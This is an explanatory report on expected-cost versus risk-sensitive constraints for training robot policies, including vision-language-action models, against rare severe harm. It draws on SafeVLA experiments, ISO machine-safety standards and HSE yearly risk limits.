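# Expected-cost and risk-sensitive constraints for rare, severe harm by robots

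## What is a cost constraint on a robot policy?

A cost constraint is a limit on the harm that a robot may cause while it does its task. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The designer chooses one measure of success and another of harm, and a training algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on the first while keeping the second under the limit. The limit usually applies to average harm. An average may not suit harm that should be rare, such as broken glassware, or harm that must almost never happen, such as an injury to a person.

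### Policies and episodes

A policy is the trained program that maps what a robot senses, and any instruction it receives, to actions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines it as a function from the state of the world to a probability distribution over actions, so a robot may act differently in the same state. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task, in simulation or on a real robot. Because rooms, objects and people also change between episodes, one safe episode proves little about a policy, and the constraints in this report apply to the whole range of episodes the policy could produce.

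Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot actions. Older robots mostly had separate modules for perception, planning and control, whereas *VLSA* (2025) describes VLAs as one end-to-end framework for visual encoding, language understanding and action control. In a VLA, a visual encoder turns images into numerical features, a language model combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the commands for the robot (Li, Yin and colleagues, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026). RT-2, a system from 2023, has 55 billion parameters, and the open-source OpenVLA has 7 billion.

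Developers usually train a VLA in stages. They first train the vision and language parts on images and text from the web. They then train the whole model on recorded robot demonstrations (about 970,000 for OpenVLA) through behaviour cloning, which adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the demonstrators' actions. This objective does not include harm, so how careful the cloned policy is depends on how careful the demonstrators were and how accurately it copies them. Many VLAs also commit to several future actions after one look at the scene, so the robot briefly moves without new visual input. Developers add cost constraints at a later stage, when they fine-tune the cloned model by reinforcement learning.

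### Reward and cost

During that fine-tuning, each step of an episode produces a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a separate cost, which records unsafe events. The simplest kind is an indicator cost, which is 1 if a named event happens and 0 otherwise. If the indicator covers a whole episode ("did the robot break anything?"), its average over many episodes estimates the probability of the event.

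Adding up the costs of all the steps gives the episode cost, written C. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, built costs of this kind for a simulated household robot that looks for objects and picks them up. They wrote tests for five sorts of unsafe behaviour:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner;
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but no longer has in view;
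- damaging fragile things near the target object;
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on a table edge;
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

Each violation adds 1 to the cost, so a robot that drives into the same door frame on ten consecutive steps can accumulate a cost of 10, the same as a robot that makes ten unrelated mistakes.

Such a total mostly reflects the events that are common. Zhang and colleagues broke down the cost of a policy fine-tuned for task success alone, using a method called FLaRe. Its average episode cost was about 12.0, and roughly 96% of that came from corner collisions (7.8) and blind-spot collisions (3.7). Fragile objects contributed 0.25 and dangerous equipment 0.02.

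The researchers deliberately gave every event a cost of 1 because, they argue, severity depends on context. For example, breaking glassware in a laboratory is worse than dropping a cup at home. Their method can also take costs of any size, and they consider severity weights crucial for real deployment, but they left them to future work.

### Why cost stays apart from reward

Instead of constraining harm, a designer can subtract a penalty for it from the reward and train on the result, but the right penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision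 rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper behind that announcement, argues that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the policy will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. A fixed penalty also doesn't account for safety during training, even if the final policy is safe.

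The household-robot experiments support the first point. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of FLaRe that subtracts the costs from the reward. When the task was to find an object, the penalty cut the average episode cost from 12.4 to 4.8, but the success rate fell from 82% to 75%. When the task was to pick an object up, the penalty did not lower the cost, which was 7.5 with it and 7.1 without it. The constrained policy did better on both tasks, with a cost of 1.9 and 87% success at finding objects, and a cost of 0.4 and 93% success at picking them up.

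Ray and colleagues give two further reasons for separating cost from reward. First, safety requirements usually have a point past which reducing cost further brings no useful gain, and a ceiling on cost expresses this while a penalty does not. Second, a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" holds whatever the robot is building, so they conjecture that a cost function may carry over to a new task when a reward function would not.

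Critics reply that constraints only move the problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can produce an unsafe robot just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. Those techniques might supply the cost function, but a constraint still gives no protection against a harm that the cost omits, whichever kind of limit the designer puts on that cost.

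### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for all this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which papers in the field usually trace to Altman's work of 1999. A Markov decision process describes a world of states and actions, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds costs and a budget d. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states the problem in its plainest form:

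$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is the average total reward per episode, and J_C(π) is the average of the episode cost C. The condition on the right is an expected-cost constraint, or average-cost budget. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same scheme to a VLA, using a learned video world model to predict the costs of candidate actions.

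Ray and colleagues add up costs without discounting. Zhang and colleagues include a discount factor in their constraint, which reduces the weight of later costs. They train with a factor of 0.99, so a collision 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. In what follows, C is the undiscounted sum. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own budget, but both groups pool every kind of unsafe event into one total when they train, so minor and serious events count against the same budget.

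The budget is a human choice. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 20% of FLaRe's average cost, or about 2.3 for finding objects, and defend this as a common practice that avoids arbitrary absolute values. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it isn't based on how much breakage or injury the people around a robot would accept.

### How a limit becomes a training signal

A ceiling on an average does not by itself tell a learning algorithm which way to change the policy. The usual remedy is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a weight on cost that plays the part of the adjustable fine. The policy trains to maximise reward minus λ times cost, and at regular intervals the algorithm estimates the average episode cost of the current policy and updates the weight:

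$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha_\lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

When the average cost is above the budget, λ rises and harm is penalized more heavily. When the average is below the budget, λ falls, though never below zero, and the policy can pursue reward more freely. The step size α_λ sets how fast λ changes. In the household-robot experiments, λ started at 0.001 and climbed quickly. The average cost usually dropped below the budget within about one million of the 15 million training steps, and the success rate then kept improving slowly. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with fixed weights, and none that met the budget succeeded as often as the policy trained with the adjustable weight.

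The algorithm must also work out which actions led to the cost, since a collision may follow from a turn the robot made many steps earlier. To do this, it trains a cost critic, which estimates the future cost from a given state and action, alongside a similar critic for reward. Using averages makes this easy because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so reward and weighted cost combine into one quantity that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. Wachi and colleagues cite this similarity between cost and reward as one reason the average-cost formulation is so popular.

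According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), current methods for the safety fine-tuning of VLAs mainly use Lagrangian penalties on expected cumulative cost, and often leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious. Overcaution can also be severe in simpler settings. Across the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, removed about 97% of the excess cost but left only 24% of the reward earned by unconstrained PPO.

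### Two policies with the same average cost

An invented example makes it possible to compare the average with other limits. Two policies do the same job.

**Policy A** causes a harmless knock in 10% of episodes. The knock has a cost of 1, and the other episodes have a cost of 0.

**Policy B** causes a serious injury in 1 episode in 1,000. That episode has a cost of 100, and the others have a cost of 0.

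Policy A has an average episode cost of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and policy B has an average episode cost of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Both exactly meet a budget of d = 0.1, so the update above would leave λ unchanged for either policy.

The cost of 100 is a judgement about how much worse an injury is than a knock, and someone else might choose 10,000. Ignoring severity is also a judgement. If every event had a cost of 1, as in the household-robot experiments, Policy B would have an average cost of 0.001 and would look a hundred times safer than Policy A.

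Researchers have proposed several limits that depend on the spread or the tail of episode cost and not only on its average, and such limits are called risk-sensitive constraints. Together with the average-cost budget, they give four kinds of limit to compare:

- An expected-cost constraint keeps the average episode cost at or below d.
- A chance constraint keeps the probability that a named harm happens, or that episode cost passes a threshold, at or below a limit δ.
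- A CVaR constraint, short for conditional value at risk, limits the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, for instance the worst 10%.
- A worst-case constraint sets a limit that every episode, or every state the robot enters, must meet.

Later sections apply each of these limits to Policies A and B.

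## How rare must an injury or a broken glass be?

Policy B injures someone in 1 episode in 1,000. If a company ran it on 10,000 robots that each did 100 tasks a day, the fleet would complete a million episodes a day, and 1,000 of them would end in a serious injury. If the policy were a thousand times safer, the fleet would still injure one person a day. A household with one of these safer robots might hardly notice the problem, because a single robot would take about 27 years to cause one injury.

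"Almost never" needs a unit, such as per task, per hour or per person per year. Engineers and regulators have set such figures for other machines, and a designer can use them to judge a budget d or a probability limit δ.

### Replaceable and irreversible harm

ISO 12100 is the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) general standard for machine safety. In a draft of its second edition, ISO (2025) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The probability depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, how often something dangerous happens, and whether a person could get out of the way. Severity depends on how bad the injuries are, from slight to fatal, and how many people one event hurts. Designers must consider the most severe harm that could realistically occur, even if it is improbable, and a record of zero accidents doesn't prove that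 the risk is low.

This definition does not specify how to combine probability and severity. An expected-cost constraint multiplies them, so Policies A and B have the same expected cost.

ISO 12100 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. Its scope excludes damage to property, although a note adds that the same process can be used to assess it. The draft standard for service robots, ISO 13482, is also "limited primarily to human safety" (ISO (2024)). A broken beaker therefore falls outside the scope of ISO 12100, and whoever pays for the glass mostly decides how often a robot may break one.

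The acceptable rate of broken glass depends on the price of the glass and the cost of preventing breakage. Suppose a flask costs $10 and a robot breaks one in every 1,000 tasks, so breakage costs the laboratory one cent per task. If the robot could halve its breakages by moving more slowly, but the lost time cost more than half a cent per task, the laboratory would do better to keep buying flasks. The average cost is the right measure here because the owner pays the total bill, and a week with many breakages costs only the price of the broken flasks.

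Compensation may help the victim, but it cannot restore a severed finger or a life. The person who gets hurt is often not the one who gains from a faster robot.

The boundary falls only roughly between objects and people, however, because a flask may hold the only sample from a year's work and most bruises heal. Safety engineers often sort injuries by whether the victim recovers. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, separates slight injuries, which are normally reversible, from serious ones, which are normally irreversible or fatal. According to OPSS, Britain's product-safety office, the European Union's guidelines on dangerous products also use reversibility to sort harms into four categories.

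### Failure rates of safety equipment

ISO 13849-1 applies to the safety-related parts of a control system, such as a light curtain and the circuit that stops a machine when someone reaches through it. To find how reliable such a part must be, the designer considers whether the injury could be irreversible, how often or how long people are in danger, and whether they could avoid the harm. The result is a performance level from a to e.

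Hauke and colleagues work through the example of a paper-cutting guillotine. The operator's hands are under the blade throughout the working day, the blade could amputate them, and it falls too fast to dodge. These three conditions lead to level e, the strictest.

Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Multiplying an hourly rate by an episode's length in hours gives the probability per episode, which is accurate when the result is very small. A five-minute episode lasts one twelfth of an hour, so 10⁻⁶ per hour becomes about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per episode. The last column below applies the upper end of each range to the fleet that runs a million episodes a day.

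| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Per five-minute episode | In the fleet, at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 a day |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1 a day |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 every 4 days |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ to 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 every 12 days |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 every 120 days |

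A dangerous failure, such as a light curtain that no longer stops the robot, leads to an injury only if the robot threatens someone before anyone notices the fault.

These figures also rate safety equipment, not learned behaviour. Hauke and colleagues separate the safety-related parts of a control system from the rest, which is usually much larger and only carries out normal operations. A VLA that decides how to move a cup belongs to the rest. Even for the safety-related parts, the hourly figure reflects the circuit's layout, component reliability, self-tests, and faults that disable several channels at once. It doesn't include software errors, which designers control through rules for writing and testing software.

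A learned policy's mistakes are more like software errors than failures of worn-out parts, since every copy of the policy has them from the first day. The ISO 12100 draft lists both design errors and unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of AI as causes of malfunction. A VLA that stops learning before its release can still malfunction because of design errors. No performance level gives the probability that such a policy will hurt someone.

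The two kinds of figure can still be combined. Suppose Policy B runs behind a guard that, when working, stops every injurious movement. The guard fails once in a million hours and staff take 100 hours to notice, so it is out of action for about 1 hour in 10,000. Injuries then fall from 1 in 1,000 episodes to about 1 in 10 million, and the fleet injures one person about every ten days instead of 1,000 people a day. This gain depends on the guard recognising every dangerous movement, which is hard to arrange when the robot works next to people.

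### Robots that touch people

ISO revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025. The standard now divides robots into two classes, according to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025). A Class I robot has at most 10 kg of moving parts, cannot exceed 250 mm per second, and cannot push with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object. Its safety functions need only reach level b. All other robots are Class II and need level d. One way to meet level d is to have a rate of dangerous failures below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or fewer than one in about 258 years of continuous running.

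The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits on force and pressure for robots that share a workspace with people and have no fence. ISO has since moved its content into ISO 10218-2, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), explains that nobody can rule out a collision when people and robots work together, so the limits hold the strain on the body to the threshold of pain or to the onset of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise. Researchers at the University of Mainz mapped pain thresholds by pressing a small plunger against the body. Ferraro and colleagues report that 50 newtons is below the onset of pain for every area they studied.

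These limits apply to each contact. A robot that touches 999 people gently still may not hit the next one hard, so the limits are closer to a worst-case constraint than to a constraint on the average.

It also assumes a fairly blunt surface. A force of 50 newtons spread over the standard's minimum contact area of 0.5 cm² produces a pressure of 100 newtons per cm². The same force on a knife tip with an area of 1 mm² would produce 5,000 newtons per cm². The first part of ISO 10218 covers the arm without its tool, and whoever builds the arm into a working system must assess the tool. In a factory, that person usually knows what the robot will hold. A VLA may pick up whatever the instruction names, so limiting the arm's force does not by itself make the robot safe.

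ISO 10218-2 does not cover home robots, because it excludes household products and service robots that the public can access (ISO, 2025). Its exclusion of medical uses does not extend to automated laboratories. Service robots come under ISO 13482, whose second edition is in the approval phase (ISO). The 2024 draft follows ISO 13849's approach and defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits.

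### What accident records show

Injury records might offer another benchmark, but the available figures are mostly counts rather than rates. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), an analysis of severe-injury reports to the US workplace-safety agency, found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

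Turning these counts into rates requires knowing how many hours the robots worked or how many tasks they did. The counts are uncertain too. Claims Journal (2019) quoted the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health as warning that the lack of standard codes for robot injuries makes their frequency hard to identify. Workplace figures may also be a poor guide to the risk from a VLA in a kitchen, where there are no trained operators and there may be children.

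Simulations do give results per episode. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured for the household robot trained only for task success, the fleet would log 250,000 units of fragile-object cost and 20,000 units of dangerous-equipment cost a day. The dangerous-equipment rate, 0.02 per episode, is about 240,000 times the upper limit for level d, though it covers events such as touching a lit stove rather than injuries to people. Showing by trial that a policy met the limit would take millions of episodes.

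### Yearly limits on the risk of death

Britain's regulator for safety at work, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states its limits per person and per year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives these guidelines for the risk that an individual will die:

- 1 in 1,000 a year is the most that is just tolerable for a worker.
- 1 in 10,000 a year is the equivalent for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".
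- 1 in a million a year or less is broadly acceptable for either group.

Between the upper limits and the lower one, whoever creates the risk must keep it as low as is reasonably practicable. HSE describes these limits as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and says the upper ones rarely matter in practice because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and 1 in 389,000 service workers died at work.

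For a robot that does 100 tasks a day around one person, or 36,500 a year, the public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year works out to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per task, and the broadly acceptable level to 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Across 10,000 homes with one resident each, the public limit corresponds to one death a year and the broadly acceptable level to one death a century.

HSE applies these figures only to deaths. For a major injury or deafness, it often puts a monetary value on reducing the risk, based on how society rates that harm relative to death. So even irreversible injuries can have a price in official decisions, which complicates the contrast with glassware. HSE argues that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk when used alone, while a fixed limit for everyone, used alone, can push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases and disproportionate expense. It therefore combines the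 two, setting a limit that benefits do not normally override and weighing costs against benefits mainly below it. For glassware, weighing costs against benefits is usually enough.

The ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year is a limit on an average, the mean of a cost that is 1 if a given person dies that year and 0 otherwise. Limits on averages are therefore normal in safety regulation. The household-robot budget differs from HSE's limits because it pools costs involving door frames, vases and stoves into one total. Each HSE limit covers a single named event, so a robot could not offset an extra death by breaking fewer vases.

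An average can hide a higher risk to some people. HSE put the yearly risk of death from domestic gas at 1 in 1.51 million, averaged over the whole population of Great Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable level. Tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a greater risk, and HSE took enforcement action despite the low average. A robot's average risk over all homes could similarly hide a much higher risk in homes with toddlers.

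HSE applies a separate limit to accidents that kill many people at once. For a major industrial site, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years average 0.01 deaths a year, the same as for 100 workers who each face an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000. Doubling both risks would put the site over its limit, while the workers would still be well below their limit of 1 in 1,000 a year.

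## What does an average-cost budget guarantee, and what does it allow?

A limit on average cost also limits how often costly episodes can happen. Costs are never negative, so if a fraction p of episodes cost at least x each, those episodes alone add at least p × x to the average. An average of at most d therefore leaves room for a fraction of at most d/x:

$$P(C \ge x) \le \frac{d}{x}$$

For any robot and any task, Markov's inequality guarantees that under an average-cost budget of 0.1, an episode cost of 100 or more occurs at most once in 1,000 episodes on average. Policy B injures someone exactly that often, so nobody can tighten this bound without knowing more about the policy.

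At the budgets that robot experiments use, the inequality rules out very little. Zhang and colleagues gave their household robot a budget of about 2.3 for finding objects. Ignoring discounting, that budget allows up to 23% of episodes to cost 10 or more, or every episode to cost 2.

The budget also limits the true average cost, which developers can only estimate from a finite number of episodes, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that approximation and sampling errors can push even the average over budget.

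### Counting unsafe steps

Designers often want to limit the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode. They can do this with an average if they give each unsafe step a cost of 1. Let U_t be 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The probability that at least one step is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps (the union bound), and that sum is the average number of unsafe steps:

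$$P(\text{any unsafe step}) \le \sum_t P(U_t = 1) = E\Bigl[\sum_t U_t\Bigr]$$

If a policy averages at most δ unsafe steps per episode, the probability that it does anything unsafe in an episode is at most δ. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result and use a smoothed form of the cost to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

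They add that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and can be much stricter than needed when one incident lasts many steps. Suppose a robot that gets stuck against a cabinet stays there for 50 steps. The average number of unsafe steps is then 50 times the probability of getting stuck. A designer who wants that probability to stay below 1 in 1,000, and so limits the average to 0.001 unsafe steps, has actually required it to stay below 1 in 50,000. The robot may have to move very slowly or abandon tasks to meet this unintended limit.

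The designer also cannot tell from the average how often episodes are unsafe. An average of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode could come from a one-step touch in 1 episode in 20, or a 50-step collision in 1 episode in 1,000. An indicator cost that is 1 if an episode contains any unsafe step and 0 otherwise avoids this problem, because its average is the fraction of episodes that are unsafe.

Discounting, by contrast, weakens the guarantee because later violations count for less. Mestres and colleagues found that discounting improved their results in practice, and they calculated how much it weakens the guarantee. With a factor of 0.99 per step, the bound on the probability of harm rises from δ to δ times the average of 1/0.99^t over the steps t of the episode. For 600 steps that average is nearly 70, so a target of 1 in 1,000 guarantees only that the probability of harm is at most about 7 in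 100.

### How an average hides severe harm

Suppose training starts from Policy A, whose harmless knocks use up the whole budget of 0.1. If the robot learns a path that avoids the knocks, its average cost drops to 0 and the Lagrange multiplier falls. The robot can then learn a faster movement that seriously injures someone once in 1,000 episodes. The average cost rises back to 0.1, and the constraint holds throughout.

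Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, objected that the average treats infrequent severe costs as equal to frequent mild ones. They proposed expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which measures how long unsafe behaviour continues without a break. For each episode, they divided the longest run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then took the largest value in each batch of episodes and averaged these values over batches. In their experiments, they averaged only the worst tenth of batches.

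They tested the measure on a simulated agent that must get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone around it. In the hardest version, two established algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, had the same rate of unsafe steps over all of training, 0.11. But in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's violations lasted much longer.

A third algorithm, TRPO-Lag, had the lowest EMCC in that period, 0.19, although its final policy went straight through the forbidden zone and had an average cost of 9 against a limit of 5. Its route through the zone was short, so each run of unsafe steps was short too. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the average cost. Even so, EMCC measures how long unsafe behavior lasts rather than how much injury it causes, so a robot that leans on a wall for ten steps scores worse than one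 that breaks a person's finger in a single step.

Later work found the same weakness in averages. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two methods on a simulated four-legged robot. Both exceeded their budgets by about 2.2 on average, but one went over in 18% of episodes, by about 12 each time, and the other in 36% of episodes, by about 6. Because of this weakness, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report the worst 10% of episodes separately in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*.

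A budget that pools several kinds of harm allows one kind to increase if another decreases enough. Zhang and colleagues' constrained policy had a total cost of 1.77, compared with 12.0 for FLaRe, mostly because the robot had fewer corner and blind-spot collisions. But its cost for touching dangerous equipment was higher, at 0.065 compared with 0.020.

The improvement is consistent across all five categories, as the researchers say, when compared with the cloned policy from which training started, which had a dangerous-equipment cost of 0.218. Compared with FLaRe, however, that cost rose to 0.065. The rise may be chance, because it amounts to 13 violations instead of 4 over the 200 test scenes that the figures appear to cover. But the multiplier could hardly have corrected a real rise, since 0.065 is less than 3% of the budget.

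Averaging over tasks can hide a dangerous situation in the same way. If a person is near the robot in 1% of its tasks, and the robot hurts them in 10% of those, it hurts someone in 0.1% of all tasks, which is Policy B's injury rate. That rate looks small because 99% of the tasks put nobody in danger. If the owner moves the robot to a care home where somebody is nearby in half of its tasks, the injury rate rises to 5% with the same policy.

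Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in language models in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and named it "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The second answer is unsafe because its cost is above 0, but the average cost of −2.5 meets a limit of 0. They also took a model whose average cost was within the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint made it no safer. Training that counted only the positive part of each cost, so that safe answers could not offset unsafe ones, reduced the number of unsafe answers.

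Robot costs usually can't be negative, so a safe task can't offset the cost of an injury. But it still lowers the average by adding to the number of tasks. If the designer can tell which tasks have a person nearby, a separate budget for those tasks would reveal the 10% injury rate.

### The case for averages

Defenders of averages can reply that Policy B passes because the cost assigned to an injury, 100, was too low. Expected-utility theory values an uncertain prospect by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. It is the standard approach to risk in decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), and many technical fields define risk as probability multiplied by severity. For a large fleet, total harm comes very close to the average multiplied by the number of episodes, so if the costs measure harm correctly,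 a lower average means less harm.

Suppose an injury is 10,000 times as bad as a knock. Policy B then has an average cost of 10, or 100 times the budget. By Markov's inequality, to guarantee that an event's probability is at most p with a budget of d, a designer must give the event a cost of at least d/p. For HSE's limit on the risk of death to the public, which came to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per task, and a budget of 0.1, a death would have to cost about 37 million times as much as a knock.

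Separate budgets avoid the need for weights. The designer gives injury its own indicator cost and limit, say 1 in a million episodes, and sets another budget for knocks. Policy B exceeds the injury limit by a factor of 1,000, however few knocks it causes. Each budget has its own multiplier and still limits an average.

Averages also keep the problem solvable. Let ρ(s, a) be the average number of times per episode that the policy takes action a in state s. The average cost is then a weighted sum of these visit frequencies:

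$$J_C(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a)$$

The average reward is also linear in how often the robot takes each action in each state. These frequencies must balance, because the robot leaves each state as often as it enters it, except where episodes start and end. The balance conditions are linear too, so when there are few enough states and actions to list, finding the best policy within the budgets is a linear programme, which computers can solve exactly. A limit on the worst episodes does not fit this form, because whether an episode counts as one of the worst depends on everything that has happened in it so far.

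Training can be much harder under the alternatives to an average-cost budget. Peng and colleagues call finding a language model that is safe on every answer "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)", and say this is why earlier researchers settled for averages. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), also about language models, argues that a limit on each answer makes training brittle, because training then responds mainly to the largest violation.

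The mathematical advantage shrinks for large models, though. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also notes that Lagrangian methods guarantee the constraint only on average, and that one cannot average a large model's parameters to get a single policy that satisfies it. Because average cost is linear, mixing in a reckless policy can also meet the budget. If a careful policy has an average cost of 0 and a reckless one has an average cost of 1, choosing the reckless policy at random for 1 episode in 10 meets a budget of 0.1. Such a mixture can be the best solution to the problem as stated.

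### Disputed weights and uncompensated victims

The defence depends on severity weights that people can agree on. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to build a severity scale for VLAs in simulated kitchens and tabletop settings. They argue that a plain count of violations is too crude, because under a 200-newton limit a 201-newton contact and a 500-newton impact each count as one violation. Their index divides the excess over a limit by a fixed scale, which is 200 newtons for contact force, and caps the result at 1. A force of 201 newtons therefore scores 0.005, and 400 newtons or more scores 1. Each episode receives the score of its worst violation.

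Setting the scale took a good deal of judgement. For most limits, a violation counts as fully severe at twice the limit. For contact force, Fan and colleagues borrowed that ratio as a rule of thumb from the ISO specification on human-robot contact. A held object reaches the top score at a tilt of 30 degrees, and an object the robot should have left alone reaches it after moving 10 millimetres. The researchers warn that equal scores do not mean equal harm. Their scenes contain no people, so the index cannot be used to compare a spilled cup with an injured hand.

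The index also captures safety violations that success rates miss. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but they broke at least one safety limit in 18% to 28% of episodes.

Expected-utility theory also supports averaging harm better than it supports setting a budget for it. In the theory, every injury counts against a policy. Under a budget, the Lagrange multiplier falls towards 0 while the average cost stays below the budget d, and training then no longer penalises the remaining harm. HSE's requirement to keep risk as low as is reasonably practicable avoids this.

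Other objections concern who suffers the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk gives two choices in which the theory conflicts with common judgements:

- One person dies with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or fifty people die with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The fifty-person risk has half as many expected deaths, so the theory does not permit anyone to prefer the smaller accident.
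- One person faces a 90% chance of being killed, or a hundred people each face a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the theory requires exposing the one person.

A fleet operator would face something like the second choice if a software update made a hundred homes slightly safer but one wheelchair user's home far more dangerous. The wheelchair user would get no benefit from the added safety in the other homes. *Risk Ethics* traces this problem to the impersonal nature of the theory, under which a large enough advantage to some people can always justify a disadvantage to another.

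The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests a limited right against being exposed to risk, which others may override if the person belongs to a fair system of shared risks and benefits. An absolute right would ban driving in any town where other people live. Drivers meet the condition because they endanger one another and all get to drive. A cleaner in an office where delivery robots serve only the tenants bears risk without sharing the benefit. The encyclopedia's entry on *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that expected-utility theory may struggle to accommodate absolute moral constraints, and many people would count "do not injure a bystander" as one.

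Most of these objections concern adding harms together, across kinds of harm or across people. Setting separate budgets for each severe harm and each group at risk answers much of the criticism while still constraining the average. Separate budgets need more data, though, because each one covers fewer and rarer events.

### An average-cost budget on a household robot

SafeVLA, by Zhang and colleagues, is the leading attempt to apply an average-cost budget to a VLA. The simulator automatically applies SafeVLA's five tests for unsafe behaviour, called safety predicates. The corner and dangerous-equipment tests each cover a single step. A collision counts as a corner violation if little of the surrounding floor is reachable.

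The other three tests cover a stretch of the episode and assign the cost at its last step. The simulator finds precariously placed items by giving each object a tiny push and recording which ones move. None of the five tests covers contact with a person.

The researchers tried budgets of 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's average cost, or about 1.2, 2.3 and 5.8 for finding objects. Stricter budgets produced lower costs, and the strictest slightly reduced the success rate. The results below are for unseen houses with the 20% budget.

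| Task | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, constrained | Success, FLaRe | Success, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.356 | 1.854 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.076 | 0.372 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find an object and pick it up | 43.364 | 8.084 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

The constrained policy was better on every measure in the table, which is strong evidence that an average-cost budget can make a VLA collide much less without hurting its task performance. The paper's headline 83.58% cost reduction is the fall in the sum of the three averages. The combined task accounts for more than two thirds of FLaRe's sum, so it largely determines that figure.

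Meeting the budget in one set of episodes did not guarantee meeting it in another. When the researchers changed the colours, lighting or materials in the simulated houses, the average cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, depending on the change. The higher costs exceeded the budget of 2.3 but were far below FLaRe's cost in normal conditions. The choice of training scenes had a larger effect. A policy given the same constrained training in simple one-room scenes without the five kinds of hazard had an average cost of 5.0 in the full test.

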